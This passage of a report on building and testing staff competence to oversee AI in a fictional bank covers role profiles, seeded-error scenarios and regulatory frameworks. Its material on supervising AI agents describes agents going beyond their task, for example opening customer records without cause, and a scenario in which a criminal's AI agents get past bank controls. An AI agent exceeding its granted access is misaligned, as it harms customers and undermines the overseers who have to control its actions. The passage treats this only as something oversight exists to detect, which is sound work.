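| AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers of AI in the EU | Binding since February 2025, softer since July 2026 | No test or guaranteed level |
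| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk AI | Binding for credit scoring from December 2027 | Necessary competence, with no method named |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that take automated decisions about people | Binding since May 2018 | No test, though guidelines expect reviewers to be competent |
| UK certification rules | Banks, for listed jobs | Binding on banks since March 2016 | Assessment at least once a year, by a method the bank chooses |
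| FCA Training and Competence rules | Firms, for listed and mostly retail activities | Binding | Demonstrated competence, plus an exam for some activities |
| EU board suitability rules | Banks and their directors | Binding | Assessment of individuals and of the whole board |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Financial institutions | Voluntary, final version October 2026 | Training and periodic review of skills |

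None of these laws or supervisory documents requires a bank to test its credit officers on realistic cases that contain planted errors. The Financial Stability Board's draft recommends scenario tests, but for cyber security. It mentions a British library of scenarios, including one in which a criminal uses AI agents to get past a bank's controls and create false staff accounts. Such an exercise tests whether the bank can withstand and recover from an attack, not whether its credit officers question AI recommendations.

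The closest model may be an EU rule for algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. Investment firms must employ enough people with the skills to manage their trading algorithms, specify what those skills are, keep them up to date through continuous training, and evaluate them regularly. The regulation doesn't prescribe scenario tests either, but it does require a written standard for judging staff. It doesn't apply to lending, so Aldermoor would have to adopt this approach voluntarily, starting with a written standard for its credit officers.

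## Defining the competence each role needs

A role profile is a written statement of what the holder of a role must be able to do with AI outputs, to what standard and on what evidence. Aldermoor could borrow one from another bank, but the other bank's document tool probably makes different mistakes. The profile will be more useful if Aldermoor derives it from its own decisions and its own systems:

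1. List the decisions that AI influences.
2. For each decision, record who accepts the output, who reviews it, who approves the system and who may stop it.
3. List the ways the output can be wrong, and who is placed to notice each one.
4. Write each requirement as a task that someone can observe.
5. Set the level that each task demands.
6. Name the evidence that will show the holder can do it.

A coverage check then compares all the profiles with the list of failures to find any failure that nobody can notice or nobody has the authority to act on.

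### Decisions, rights and failures

Most banks would start from an inventory of their AI systems. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final AI guidelines in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that an inventory should record each system's approved uses, its training data and the people accountable for it. Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* reports that the draft guidelines also included each system's dependencies. That entry matters at Aldermoor because it would show that the credit model depends on the document tool. The inventory can be simple, and the Financial Stability Board has seen banks with little AI keep theirs in a spreadsheet.

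But an inventory lists systems, and one system can influence several decisions. Aldermoor's credit model affects a loan's interest rate as well as its approval. Suppose a misread insurance payout lowers a firm's default probability from 6% to 4%. The recommendation is "approve" either way, but the interest rate falls from 8.5% to 7.5%, which costs Aldermoor €800 in the first year of an €80,000 loan. A credit officer whose profile covers only approvals and refusals has no reason to pursue this error. The list should also include decisions about the systems themselves, such as where to set the 8% limit and whether to install a supplier's new release.

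The Financial Stability Board's June draft suggests keeping a matrix of who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, and recommends that people who did not help design a system monitor it after launch. At Aldermoor, credit officers accept or override the credit model's recommendations, the head of small-business lending reviews the results and may suspend the model, and the validator approves it. The document tool's row has fewer entries. If the IT department bought the tool as office software, nobody has approved it for use in lending or has the authority to stop it.

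The list of failures can come from validation reports, past overrides, incidents and supplier disclosures. The Association of Banks in Singapore's March 2026 handbook on generative AI safeguards, based on more than 30 uses at member institutions, may also help. According to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*, one of the handbook's two case studies covers document extraction and summarisation, so that case study would suit Aldermoor's tool quite well.

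A person can notice a failure in time only if she sees the information that reveals it early enough. A credit officer can find a misread payout in a single file, but not that the model underrates variable-rate debt or treats men and women differently, because those faults show only across many loans. Making credit officers responsible for finding such faults would achieve nothing, however able the officers are.

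### Writing a task that someone can observe

Many job descriptions would cover all this with "understands the limitations of AI tools". Nobody can watch a person understand something, so two managers could easily disagree about whether an officer meets the requirement. A better sentence has a fixed pattern: given this, the holder can do that, to this standard, in this time. For the credit officer, it might read:

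> Given a firm's accounts and the figures the document tool extracted, the credit officer finds errors that would change the decision or the price. She catches at least 80% of them, disputes no more than 5% of sound files, and takes at most 20 minutes per file.

A bank can work out what a given hit rate and false alarm rate would mean in practice, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the document tool's errors change 360 of Aldermoor's 6,000 recommendations a year, or 6%. With a hit rate of 80%, officers catch 288 of these and miss 72. With a false alarm rate of 5%, they also dispute 282 of the other 5,640. These mistaken disputes do little harm here, because the officer asks for a new score rather than simply making the opposite decision. If each takes half an hour, they take up 141 hours a year.

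The head of small-business lending then has to decide whether 72 wrong decisions or prices a year are tolerable. If they aren't, Aldermoor could demand a hit rate of 95%, which would reduce the number to 18. But people may not be able to reach 95% in 20 minutes, and repairing the document tool may well be cheaper than trying to get them there.

### Setting the level

A bank has to decide how strict each standard should be and how far the person in the role must pursue a problem. An officer should be able to diagnose and correct a misread figure herself, but if the credit model is at fault, she only needs to notice that something is odd and escalate it.

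The Financial Stability Board's draft relates human oversight to a system's materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice* explains that Singapore's draft guidelines used impact, complexity and reliance. Reliance depends on how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. These factors help a bank decide how much oversight a system needs. To decide what one person must be able to do, the bank should also consider whether she can reverse a mistake and how much time she has.

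- **Materiality** is how much harm a wrong output can do. It mainly affects how many errors the holder may miss, so Aldermoor might demand a higher hit rate for loans above €150,000.
- **Autonomy** changes the kind of task, from judging single cases to setting limits.
- **Reversibility** affects when the holder has to notice. Aldermoor can reconsider a refused application next week, but it can't easily recover a loan that the firm has already spent.
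- **Explainability** affects how much she has to find out for herself. When a system gives no usable reasons, the reviewer must compare its inputs and outputs with other evidence.
- **Time available** limits what the bank can reasonably demand. An analyst who handles 200 alerts in seven and a half hours has two minutes and 15 seconds for each.

Scoring each factor from 1 to 5 and adding up the points is a bad idea, because it can lead a bank to demand more competence when the analyst needs more time. The alert analyst's role would get a high total, since money laundering is serious and a criminal payment is hard to recall. The bank would conclude that it needs extremely competent analysts, but even they can't trace a chain of companies in two minutes. The bank has to give them more time or fewer alerts, or accept a lower standard.

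Some uses need no role profile. Singapore's final guidelines allow basic policies for AI that could do little harm, such as a tool that proofreads emails or summarises internal meetings, while credit decisions need stricter controls.

### The credit officer's profile

For Aldermoor's credit officers, the method could produce six tasks. The evidence for most of them is a scenario assessment, in which an assessor scores how a person handles a realistic case. Some cases contain seeded errors, which are mistakes the bank includes on purpose.

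| Given | The credit officer can | Standard and time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and bank transactions, with the recommendation hidden | Estimate the firm's sales and judge whether its risk is low, medium or high | Sales within 15% and the right risk group in 9 of 10 files, in 10 minutes each | Scenario assessment |
| The accounts and the extracted figures | Find errors that would change the decision or price | Hit rate of at least 80%, false alarm rate of at most 5%, in 20 minutes each | Scenario assessment with seeded errors |
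| A figure she knows is wrong | Get a new score, then accept, override or escalate within her decision rights | Right action in 9 of 10 files, on the same day | Scenario assessment and a sample of her real files |
| News that the model doesn't use, such as the loss of the firm's largest customer | Decide whether it justifies an override, and write down why | A second lender can verify the reason, on the same day | Sample of her real overrides |
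| The validator's list of the model's known limits | Recognise a file that falls outside them, and escalate it | 9 of 10 such files, before deciding | Scenario assessment |
| The same fault in a second file | Report it to the system's business owner with both examples | Every time, within one working day | Scenario assessment and her past reports |

The first two tasks take half an hour per file. For an officer with 300 applications a year, that is 150 hours, or about a month's work. Aldermoor has to give officers this time or lower the standard, because they would learn to ignore a profile that assumes time they don't have.

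The validator should discover that the model underrates variable-rate debt and add this to the list of known limits. The officer's profile doesn't require her to discover it. Once it is on the list, she only has to see that a firm has a lot of variable-rate debt and escalate the file.

CFOtech Asia reports that the Singaporean bank DBS has given basic AI training to all 40,000 employees and has retrained more than 11,000 for roles that AI has greatly changed. This is a serious effort, but such counts wouldn't be evidence that employees can do any of the six tasks.

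### The model validator's profile

A validator needs to meet stricter standards than a loan officer because an error she misses affects every application until somebody else finds it, while one the officer misses usually affects a single loan. But she has weeks rather than minutes to meet those standards.

| Given | The model validator can | Standard and time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the lending process | Identify every system that can change the recommendation, and put it in the test plan | Misses none, before testing starts | A practice process with one hidden dependency |
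| 400 past files, with the correct figures and the tool's figures | Estimate how often the tool's errors change the recommendation, and how uncertain the estimate is | A second specialist gets the same result, within two weeks | Independent recalculation |
| The credit model and its training data | Find borrowers or economic conditions that the data barely cover, and test the model on them | Finds 4 of 5 seeded weaknesses, within four weeks | A copy of the model with seeded weaknesses |
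| The test results | Approve, attach conditions or reject, and write limits that officers can apply | Three officers sort the same ten files correctly, within one week | A trial with the three officers |
| A supplier's new release | Decide what to retest and whether the release may go live | Within five working days | Scenario assessment and her past decisions |

The second task is harder than it looks because the validator can't work out how many recommendations are wrong from a supplier's claim that its tool reads, say, 80% of data items correctly. Some errors, such as a misspelt street name, don't affect the recommendation, but one wrong sales figure can turn a refusal into an approval. The validator therefore has to run each file through the credit model twice, once with the tool's figures and once with the correct ones, and count how often the recommendation changes.

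Suppose it changes in 24 of the 400 files (6%). The 95% confidence interval is about 4% to 9%, so between roughly 240 and 530 of Aldermoor's 6,000 annual recommendations could be wrong. If she had tested only 50 files and found three errors, the estimate would still be 6%, but the interval would run from 2% to 16%, and Aldermoor would hardly know whether the problem was small or very large. A validator who reports only the 6%, without the interval, hasn't met the standard.

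The fourth task belongs in the profile because a validator can be an excellent statistician and still write limits that no lender can use. For example, an officer assessing a joinery firm can't apply "Performance may degrade under distributional shift", even though it is true, but she can act on "Escalate firms with more than half their debt at variable rates".

Aldermoor must also give the validator authority to match her skills. The Financial Stability Board's draft stresses that the people who test AI must be independent of those who develop it and have both the skill and the power to challenge them. If the document tool installs new releases automatically, the validator cannot do her last task, because she has no decision to make. Aldermoor also has only one validator, so nobody else at the bank can check her calculations. It could exchange reviews with another bank or pay an outside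 specialist for a few days a year.

### The coverage check

Each role's profile may look sensible even if the profiles together leave a failure uncovered. To check for this, Aldermoor can take each failure from its list and name one role that can notice it and one that is authorised to act on it. Sometimes the same role does both.

| Failure | Able to notice | Authorised to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
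| The document tool misreads a figure in one file | Credit officer | Credit officer | Covered |
| It makes the same mistake in many files | Credit officer | Nobody | Gap |
| A new release makes a new kind of mistake | Nobody before it goes live | Nobody | Gap |
| The credit model underrates variable-rate debt | Model validator | Model validator | Covered |
| The model treats men and women differently | Compliance officer, but she doesn't receive results by group | Business owner | Gap |
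| Officers approve recommendations without reading the files | Business owner | Business owner | Covered if he tests some officers with seeded errors |

To close the second row's gap, Aldermoor could let the head of small-business lending suspend the document tool, since he can already suspend the credit model. The bank could require the supplier to announce new releases in advance, and the validator could run a fixed set of old files through each one. The gap in the fifth row is a lack of information, so the remedy is to send the compliance officer a different report.

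Naming a single role in each cell is worthwhile even when several people might notice a failure. If the officer, the business owner and the auditor are all vaguely responsible for misread figures, each may assume that the others are looking. The bank can still add a second check for serious failures. If an officer and a second reviewer each miss 20% of errors, both will miss only 4%, provided that their mistakes are independent. Often they won't be. For example, a second reviewer who reads the officer's approval before opening the accounts is likely to overlook the same figure.

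Oversight may still fail even when every row of the table is covered. The first row, for example, counts as covered even though officers who just meet the standard miss one error in five. The bank therefore has to read the table alongside the standards and actual assessment results.

### Five other oversight roles

The same method gives the tasks below for five other roles. The numbers are again illustrations, and a real bank would replace them with its own.

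| Role | Given | The holder can | Standard and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert analyst | An alert and the customer's recent payments | Close, investigate or escalate it | Right in 9 of 10 test alerts, at normal working speed |
| | An AI-written reason for closing an alert | Find a payment that contradicts it | 8 of 10 seeded contradictions, in 5 minutes each |
| | 50 payments that raised no alert | Pick out any that should have raised one | 3 of 4 seeded cases, in 2 hours |
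| Business owner | Monthly approvals, overrides and missed payments | Spot a change that the mix of customers can't explain | Within one week of the figures |
| | Two reports of the same fault | Restrict the system, suspend it or justify leaving it on | On the same day |
| | A proposal for automatic approvals | Estimate how many bad loans it would let through | Within 20% of the validator's figure, in one week |
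| | An officer who never overrides the model | Find out whether she checks the files | A finding based on test files, within one month |
| Internal auditor | The AI inventory and a real lending process | Find a system that nobody tested | Misses none, within the audit |
| | 30 old loan files | Reconstruct who decided what and why, or show that the records don't allow it | A second auditor agrees on 27 of 30 |
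| | A validation report | Judge whether the tests could have found a given fault | Right for 4 of 5 faults, in one day |
| Board member | A board paper on a new use of AI | Identify what is missing, such as who may stop the system | 2 of 3 seeded omissions, before the vote |
| | A report with good average results | Ask which customers the average conceals | In the same meeting |
| | An incident | Say whether management stayed within the board's limits | At the next meeting |
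| Supervisor of AI agents | An agent's goal and the tools it can use | Write down forbidden actions and the points where it must ask for approval | Covers 9 of 10 harmful actions that a tester tries, before launch |
| | A log of 200 steps | Find where the agent went beyond its task | 4 of 5 seeded steps, in 30 minutes |
| | An agent that is causing harm | Stop it, and list the work it left half done | Stopped in 2 minutes, list in 1 hour |
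| | A new tool or a changed prompt | Decide whether the old limits are still safe | Before the agent resumes work |

The alert analyst's profile may have to change soon in some places. In 2026, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent every bank it authorises a circular, *Supporting Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Fighting Financial Crime*, as part of an effort to speed up the use of AI in monitoring money laundering. As AI takes over the simple alerts, the ones left for analysts will probably be harder. A test that uses ordinary alerts would then be easier than the job itself.

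Supervising agents differs most from existing work. A person who reviews a credit score can compare one output with one set of accounts, but an agent might produce a good result after searching customer records it had no reason to open. The Financial Stability Board's draft therefore recommends recording the agent's intermediate steps and monitoring which tools and databases it uses. To find an abnormal sequence of steps in a long log, the supervisor needs to know what a normal one looks like.

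Stopping an agent also requires knowing what it has already done. If a supervisor halts an agent after it has sent new repayment schedules to 180 of 500 borrowers, she has to know which borrowers received them. Another option in the draft is a gradual retreat from autonomous to human operation, which requires bank staff who can still do the work themselves.

Banks have little supervisory guidance to copy for this role. Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) reports that the Monetary Authority of Singapore plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance about agents would be useful. Banks that use agents before then will have to write most of the profile themselves.

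### What every director needs

A bank board can divide some abilities among its members, and is expected to under the law on bank boards. But every director has a vote, so each one needs the abilities required to vote responsibly. A simple way to tell which abilities those are is to imagine that the director with machine learning experience is too ill to attend a vote. If the others could still decide sensibly after reading a note from her, the board needs the ability in question only collectively, but if they would have to guess, every director needs it.

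Suppose Aldermoor's management proposes automatic approval for small, low-risk loans. Every director should understand that no credit officer would then notice a misread payout. They should be able to ask how many such errors the bank expects, who would find them and who could switch the system off. They should also recognise an evasive answer, such as "The model is 94% accurate", which doesn't address any of these questions.

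One director could ask, on the board's behalf, whether about 2% of firms with a predicted default risk of 2% do default, and whether this also holds for firms less than three years old. Another might know which loans fall under data protection law. The other directors should be able to follow the answers but don't need to be able to check them.

The information that boards receive can make this harder. The Financial Stability Board's draft mentions time saved, use by staff and customer satisfaction among the figures that may go to a board, along with failures, performance and audit reports. A director who sees only the first three learns that people use the system and like it. Every director should have the modest skill of noticing that such a report contains nothing about wrong outputs.

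Singapore's final guidelines don't require a separate AI committee where existing structures provide adequate oversight. That seems sensible for a bank like Aldermoor, because although a committee can prepare difficult questions, the other directors may stop asking questions themselves.

### What existing frameworks offer

A bank can start from several existing industry frameworks that describe skills for financial staff. These frameworks differ in how directly they cover questioning an AI output.

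The most detailed guidance on AI comes from MindForge, a consortium of 24 financial institutions and other firms led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore. Its March 2026 toolkit consists of a 26-page handbook for executives, a 173-page operational handbook and 23 pages of case studies (Yeo, 2026, *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions*). The 17 "considerations" in the executive handbook, as listed by the law firm Linklaters, include defining responsibilities for AI oversight and equipping employees with the necessary skills, knowledge and culture in AI governance and risk management.

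According to Hogan Lovells, each consideration comes with practices that institutions can adopt, and skills appear alongside infrastructure in a part called "Enablers". Neither firm's account includes a standard for how well a credit officer, or anyone in another role, should question an output. The toolkit therefore seems most useful for the first two steps of the method, identifying AI uses and assigning responsibility for them.

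Courses based on the toolkit are more specific about roles. NUS-AIDF (2026), a digital finance institute at the National University of Singapore, announced separate courses for risk and compliance staff, owners of AI uses, business leaders and users. At their launch, Singapore's deputy prime minister spoke of professionals who know how to use, question, govern and improve AI systems, so questioning these systems is at least an explicit aim. But "users" could include both a credit officer who decides on €80,000 loans and a colleague who uses a chatbot to polish emails, and the two need quite different abilities.

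Hong Kong's framework is older and covers banking in general. HKMA developed the *Enhanced Competency Framework* with the industry. It sets common standards at a core and a professional level but isn't a compulsory licence. Its workstreams include credit risk management, compliance, anti-money laundering and fintech. HKMA's (2021) fintech guide sets out key roles and tasks, a competency framework, learning outcomes and certification. A bank could copy this order, which is close to the method described here.

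The content of a 2021 guide can't cover the faults of a document tool that a bank bought in 2026. Lending staff would also be more likely to take the credit risk qualification than the fintech one. If only the fintech standards cover questioning a model's output, many of the people who have to do this won't be taught it.

Singapore's general skills standards for finance date from 2005, when the industry developed the IBF Standards, a system of accreditation and certification (SkillsFuture Singapore, 2019). According to SkillsFuture Singapore's *IBF unveils Skills Framework for Financial Services*, the later framework sets out technical and generic skills for each job, and people who acquire them can gain certification. Workforce Singapore's *Jobs Transformation Map*, published in October 2025, assesses how generative AI could change jobs in the sector and which skills people will need.

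The Institute of Banking and Finance (IBF), which is responsible for these standards, now recommends three foundational AI skills for the whole workforce: AI principles and applications, ethical and responsible adoption, and prompt design. It also recommends further training, specific to role and tool, for staff whose jobs use particular AI tools. Prompt design is one of the three headings but checking outputs is not, though it could be part of responsible adoption. Putting prompt design first is questionable for people in oversight roles. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants who used GPT-4 after prompt training did no better on a misleading case than those who used it without the training, and may have done worse.

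The tool-specific training could come closest to what an Aldermoor officer needs, as long as it covers how the tool fails. No national framework can cover those failures, because only the bank and its supplier know the tool well enough. A bank could use these standards for general knowledge and write its own tasks for questioning the tool's outputs.

### Profiles that age, grow or overlap

Role profiles go out of date, which is the most obvious objection to them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that the MindForge handbook will itself need periodic updates. A profile that lists a tool's faults may be accurate only until the tool's next release.

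Aldermoor can reduce the problem by keeping the tasks separate from the list of known faults. The task "Find errors that would change the decision" stays the same for years. The list, with the tool's version number at the top, would change in June from insurance payouts to owners' loans, and a manager could update that line without rewriting the profile. Old versions are also worth keeping, because the differences between two dated lists show what an officer hasn't yet learned or demonstrated. Comparing them is about as close as a bank can get to seeing a competence lag before anyone makes a mistake. The bank would decide separately when a change calls for a new test, based on what testing costs.

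Lists also tend to grow. Malaysia's skills assessment platform for finance covers 159 job roles, according to News Hub Asia's *Malaysia's first industry-wide skills assessment platform*. If a bank wrote five AI tasks for each of 159 roles, it would have 795 tasks to assess, and managers would soon be signing them off without checking. Aldermoor needs profiles only for people who hold decision rights over AI that could do real harm. Eight roles with three to six tasks each come to fewer than 50 tasks. The coverage check helps to keep the number down, since any task that doesn't help someone notice or correct a listed failure can be cut. In the credit officer's profile, the first task cut would probably be "Explains the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning".

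A more serious form of this objection is that people may look only for the faults on the list, however short it is. An officer who knows that the tool misreads insurance payouts may check the payouts and stop there. Because of this risk, the officer's first task is to form her own estimate of the firm. She can then notice a wrong figure even if nobody has seen that kind of error before. The assessments should also include some errors that aren't on the list.

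In a small bank, one person may hold several of these roles. At a savings bank with three lenders, for example, the head of credit might choose the lending software, review its results and decide the larger loans. She can learn the tasks in all three profiles, and knowing the whole process may make her better at them. But competence doesn't make her independent, and if she also tests the software she chose, nobody is well placed to tell her that she chose badly.

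The savings bank can combine most roles and separate only the validator's. It might share a validator with other savings banks or use a parent company's. According to Mondaq's account of Singapore's draft guidelines, branches and subsidiaries could rely on the parent's framework for managing AI risk. For bought systems, the Financial Stability Board's draft mentions independent auditors and pooled audits, in which several institutions examine the same supplier together. If the bank can't arrange any of these, it can restrict the software to loans small enough that a fault would not threaten the bank, and have a director who doesn't work in lending compare a few files with the accounts each quarter.

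## Building realistic scenarios

The realistic case in a scenario assessment can range from a paragraph about a loan application to a fake application placed in an officer's real queue. The costs below are rough guesses for a bank of Aldermoor's size.

| Format | What the person does | What it captures | Main weakness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written judgement questions | Reads a short case and says what she would do next | Whether she knows what to check and whom to ask | The question hints that something is wrong | An hour or two to write each one, and a dozen fit into an hour |
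| Work sample | Handles a complete file alone, with her usual documents | Whether she finds the problem without a hint | She knows it is a test | Two or three days to build, half an hour to take |
| Live simulation | Works in a copy of the bank's systems while colleagues play customers, suppliers or managers | Whether she acts in time and gets information out of people | Few cases per person | Two weeks to build, half a day and several colleagues to run |
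| Seeded errors in a real work queue | Does her normal job without knowing which item is false | What she does on an ordinary day | It can harm customers | Months of software work, then little per case |
| Group exercise for a board | Discusses a proposal or an incident with the other directors | Whether the board asks the right questions before it votes | One good director can hide the rest | A week to prepare, two or three hours of every director's time |

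Seeding comes closest to the top of Miller's pyramid, but it doesn't suit every role. A credit officer mostly reads files at her desk, and a work sample reproduces this almost exactly. A supervisor of AI agents may have to stop one within two minutes. She can't demonstrate that on paper, so she should be tested in a simulation.

The Financial Stability Board's draft describes tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an incident, as a way to assess how well financial institutions and the whole sector coordinate and respond. A board could use the same format. To find out what each director can do, Aldermoor should have them all write down their questions before the discussion starts.

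### Lessons from pilots, doctors and airport screeners

Banks can use scenarios for failures that are too rare or too expensive to learn from at work, much as airlines use flight simulators. Pilots return regularly to simulators, where an instructor can make an engine fail at take-off. Most pilots will never experience this in a real aircraft, and nobody could safely stage it in one. The failures need to vary between sessions, because repeating the same one would mainly test who remembers the last session.

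Medical schools use a different format, which Ronald Harden and colleagues introduced in Dundee in the 1970s. Students move through a series of short stations, where they might question an actor playing a patient or interpret a test result. The examiner at each station uses the same checklist for every student. Several short cases give a fairer picture than a single long one, because a student can be lucky or unlucky with one case. The actors can also mention a symptom only when asked about it, which tests whether the student thinks to ask.

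The closest parallel to a bank seeding errors is airport security. Screeners look at X-ray images of luggage all day and almost never see a bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's luggage. Screeners see more threats this way and learn whether they found them, and the airport gets a hit rate for each screener. Under EU rules, a screener whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before going back to work.

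Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined how convincing the inserted threats are. At a European airport where screeners caught 88% of inserted threats, they asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's images. The screeners considered 34% unrealistic. In some images, the threat seemed to pass through a solid object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse.

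Unrealistic threats should be easier to spot, so the 88% probably overstates how many real ones the screeners would find. A simple calculation limits how much of this the unrealistic images can explain. If screeners caught every one of them, they must have caught

$$\frac{88 - 34}{66} \approx 82\%$$

of the realistic ones. The unrealistic images therefore inflated the hit rate by at most six percentage points. Real threats may still be harder to find than even the realistic images, and screeners so rarely see a real bomb that they may not always recognise a bad imitation. Comparisons between people are on firmer ground, because Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who do well on inserted threats also do better in a certification test.

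The background strongly affected how realistic the images looked. Screeners found something unrealistic in 8% of the images where the threat was in a bag, but in 65% of those where it was among loose items in a tray. Threats in bags looked more natural when the bag was cluttered and other objects covered them. A bank's seeded errors will probably follow the same pattern. A sales figure with an extra zero is easy to plant but stands out at once, and officers would soon be looking for extra zeros instead of reading the accounts.

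### Seven steps to a test file

Suppose Aldermoor wants a work sample for its credit officers. It could build one like this:

1. Choose a task from the role profile. Here it is finding errors that would change the decision or the price.
2. Pick a plausible failure. In this case, a firm has changed the end of its accounting year, so its latest accounts cover 15 months, and the document tool treats them as covering 12. This fault isn't on the officers' list of known faults.
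3. Assemble the evidence that an officer would really have, including documents that turn out not to matter.
4. Set the time limit and any pressure to match the job.
5. Make a second version in which the AI is right.
6. Write down the acceptable responses before anyone takes the test.
7. Pilot both versions with experts who don't know the answer.

In the third step, a scenario writer can easily make the fault too obvious without noticing. She knows where it is, so she tends to include the page that reveals it and leave out the forty that don't. The opposite mistake is to include a fault that nothing in the file could reveal, which tests only luck.

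The pressure in a scenario should also come from the job. Aldermoor's officers handle little more than one application per working day, so a tight time limit would test a skill they don't need. A broker who calls twice to ask for an answer would be more realistic.

The second version, which has no fault, prevents officers from passing the test by distrusting everything. It should look as much like the faulty version as possible. If only the faulty files contain accounts with an unusual cover page, officers may learn to react to the cover page.

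Writing the good responses first prevents assessors from deciding afterwards that whatever a respected colleague did must have been reasonable. A scenario may have more than one good response, and escalating a file is often as good as correcting it.

In the pilot, three experienced lenders could take the test separately. If they disagree about the right decision, the file is ambiguous and Aldermoor should rewrite it or accept both answers. If none of them finds the fault, it may be too well hidden. Aldermoor could also give the file to someone who knows nothing about lending. If that person spots the false figure because it is in a different font, the fault is unrealistically easy to find.

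### A credit officer reviews a recommendation

Vedanthi and Moorthy suggest asking a credit executive to review an AI recommendation and identify the questions that need answers before approval. Aldermoor's test goes a step further and lets the officer find the answers. A printing firm with seven employees wants €120,000 for a new press. She has 30 minutes and receives these materials:

| Item | Contents |
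|---|---|
| Latest accounts, 14 pages | Sales of €750,000 and a profit of €60,000. The first page states that the accounts cover the 15 months to March 2026 |
| Previous accounts | Sales of €610,000 in 12 months |
| A year of bank transactions | Customers paid about €50,000 a month, net of VAT. One payment of €38,000 came from a new customer |
| An invoice | Matches the €38,000 payment, which is genuine |
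| Credit agency record | Two late payments, both since settled |
| AI recommendation, hidden for the first ten minutes | "Approve, 8.0%", a default probability of 5%, and "sales growth of 23%: lowers risk" |

The hidden fault is that the sales figure wasn't adjusted for the longer period. Sales of €750,000 in 15 months equal €600,000 a year, so the firm has shrunk slightly rather than grown by 23%. With the right figure, the default probability is 9% and the model recommends refusal. The assessor has the new score in an envelope and hands it over only if the officer asks for it.

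In a strong response, the officer might multiply the monthly payments by 12 and expect sales of about €600,000, then see €750,000 on the screen. She first suspects the €38,000 payment but drops the idea when she finds the invoice. The payment was too small to explain a €150,000 difference anyway. She returns to the accounts, notices that they cover 15 months, asks for a new score and refuses the loan. Her note reads: "Tool treated 15-month accounts as annual. Sales are €600,000 a year, not €750,000. New score 9%." Escalating the file with the same explanation would also be a good response.

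One weak response is to approve the loan because "growth is strong and late payments are settled". The officer has read the file, but only to find support for the recommendation. Another weak response is to refuse because "printing is a declining industry". The decision is right, but the officer hasn't found the error and would probably also refuse the second version of the file, which should be approved. In that version, the accounts cover 12 months, customers paid about €62,500 a month, and the firm actually grew by 23%.

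### From the London Whale to a risk officer's test

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in its chief investment office had built a position so large that people in the market called him the London Whale. The office tracked its risk with a value-at-risk (VaR) model, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. It was an ordinary statistical model that ran in spreadsheets, not AI.

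In January 2012 the office was above its VaR limit. It then switched to a new model, which according to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That brought it back under the limit. A year later the bank's own task force published its findings, and as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported, these included a spreadsheet formula that made VaR too low. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates:

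$$\frac{\text{new} - \text{old}}{(\text{new} + \text{old})/2}$$

The spreadsheet divided each change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, so the model underestimated rate movements by half. If a rate rose from 2.0% to 2.4%, the spreadsheet recorded a rise of about 9% instead of 18%. The error doesn't necessarily explain the whole fall in VaR. The office had expected lower figures from the new model, which made an error that lowered them easier to miss.

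The bank also made the model harder to challenge. The employee who ran it reported to the person who had created it. When an earlier error came to light, the bank treated it as a one-off and didn't look for more.

Other controls failed too. On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and reported that its disclosure controls were effective. According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the losses then grew to nearly $6 billion. The bank had not detected the full first-quarter losses, partly because an internal control function was ineffective. A scenario writer has to choose one of these failures, because a test covering all of them would take weeks.

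Copying the spreadsheet error would be a mistake because many risk officers know the story. The scenario can reuse its main elements, which are a risk limit under pressure, a new model that gives the answer people want, a senior colleague who vouches for it, and an error that one simple calculation would expose. Vedanthi and Moorthy propose giving a risk professional an unusual output and asking when a person should intervene. Aldermoor could use output from a machine-learning model that forecasts next year's losses on its small-business loans.

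The risk officer has an hour. Last month the model forecast losses of €12 million, above the limit of €10 million, so Aldermoor has restricted new lending. This morning a new version forecasts €6 million. She receives:

- both forecasts and the developer's release note, which predicts that forecasts will fall by 10% to 20%
- a summary of the loans, which total €1 billion in both months with the same mix of customers
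- last year's default report, with 300 defaults among 12,500 loans
- an extract of the model's input data, where the default rate is 1.2% and a small column heading reads "H1"
- an email from the head of small-business lending, who wants her to confirm by four o'clock that the bank is within its limit

The developer, who is senior to her, is available by phone. He sincerely believes that the new version is better.

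The hidden fault is that the new version treats defaults from the first half of the year as the full-year total. The right default rate is 300 out of 12,500, or 2.4%. Since Aldermoor expects to lose half of a loan that defaults, a rough forecast of its losses is €1 billion × 2.4% × 0.5 = €12 million.

A strong risk officer notices that the loans haven't changed and that the forecast has fallen much further than the release note predicted. She does the rough calculation, refuses to confirm, and keeps the restriction in place based on the old forecast. She also sends the case to the model validator and tells the head of lending in writing what would change her mind. Finding the "H1" heading would be a bonus, but it isn't required because diagnosing the model is the validator's job.

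A weak officer calls the developer, hears that the fall is an improvement, and confirms. Another weak response, more tempting because it sounds careful, is to confirm "subject to later review", but the bank will have made the loans by the time of the review.

In the second version of the test, Aldermoor has sold a quarter of the loans and the file contains the contract. The same calculation gives €9 million, which matches the model's forecast, so the officer should confirm.

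### A senior manager decides on a vendor's system

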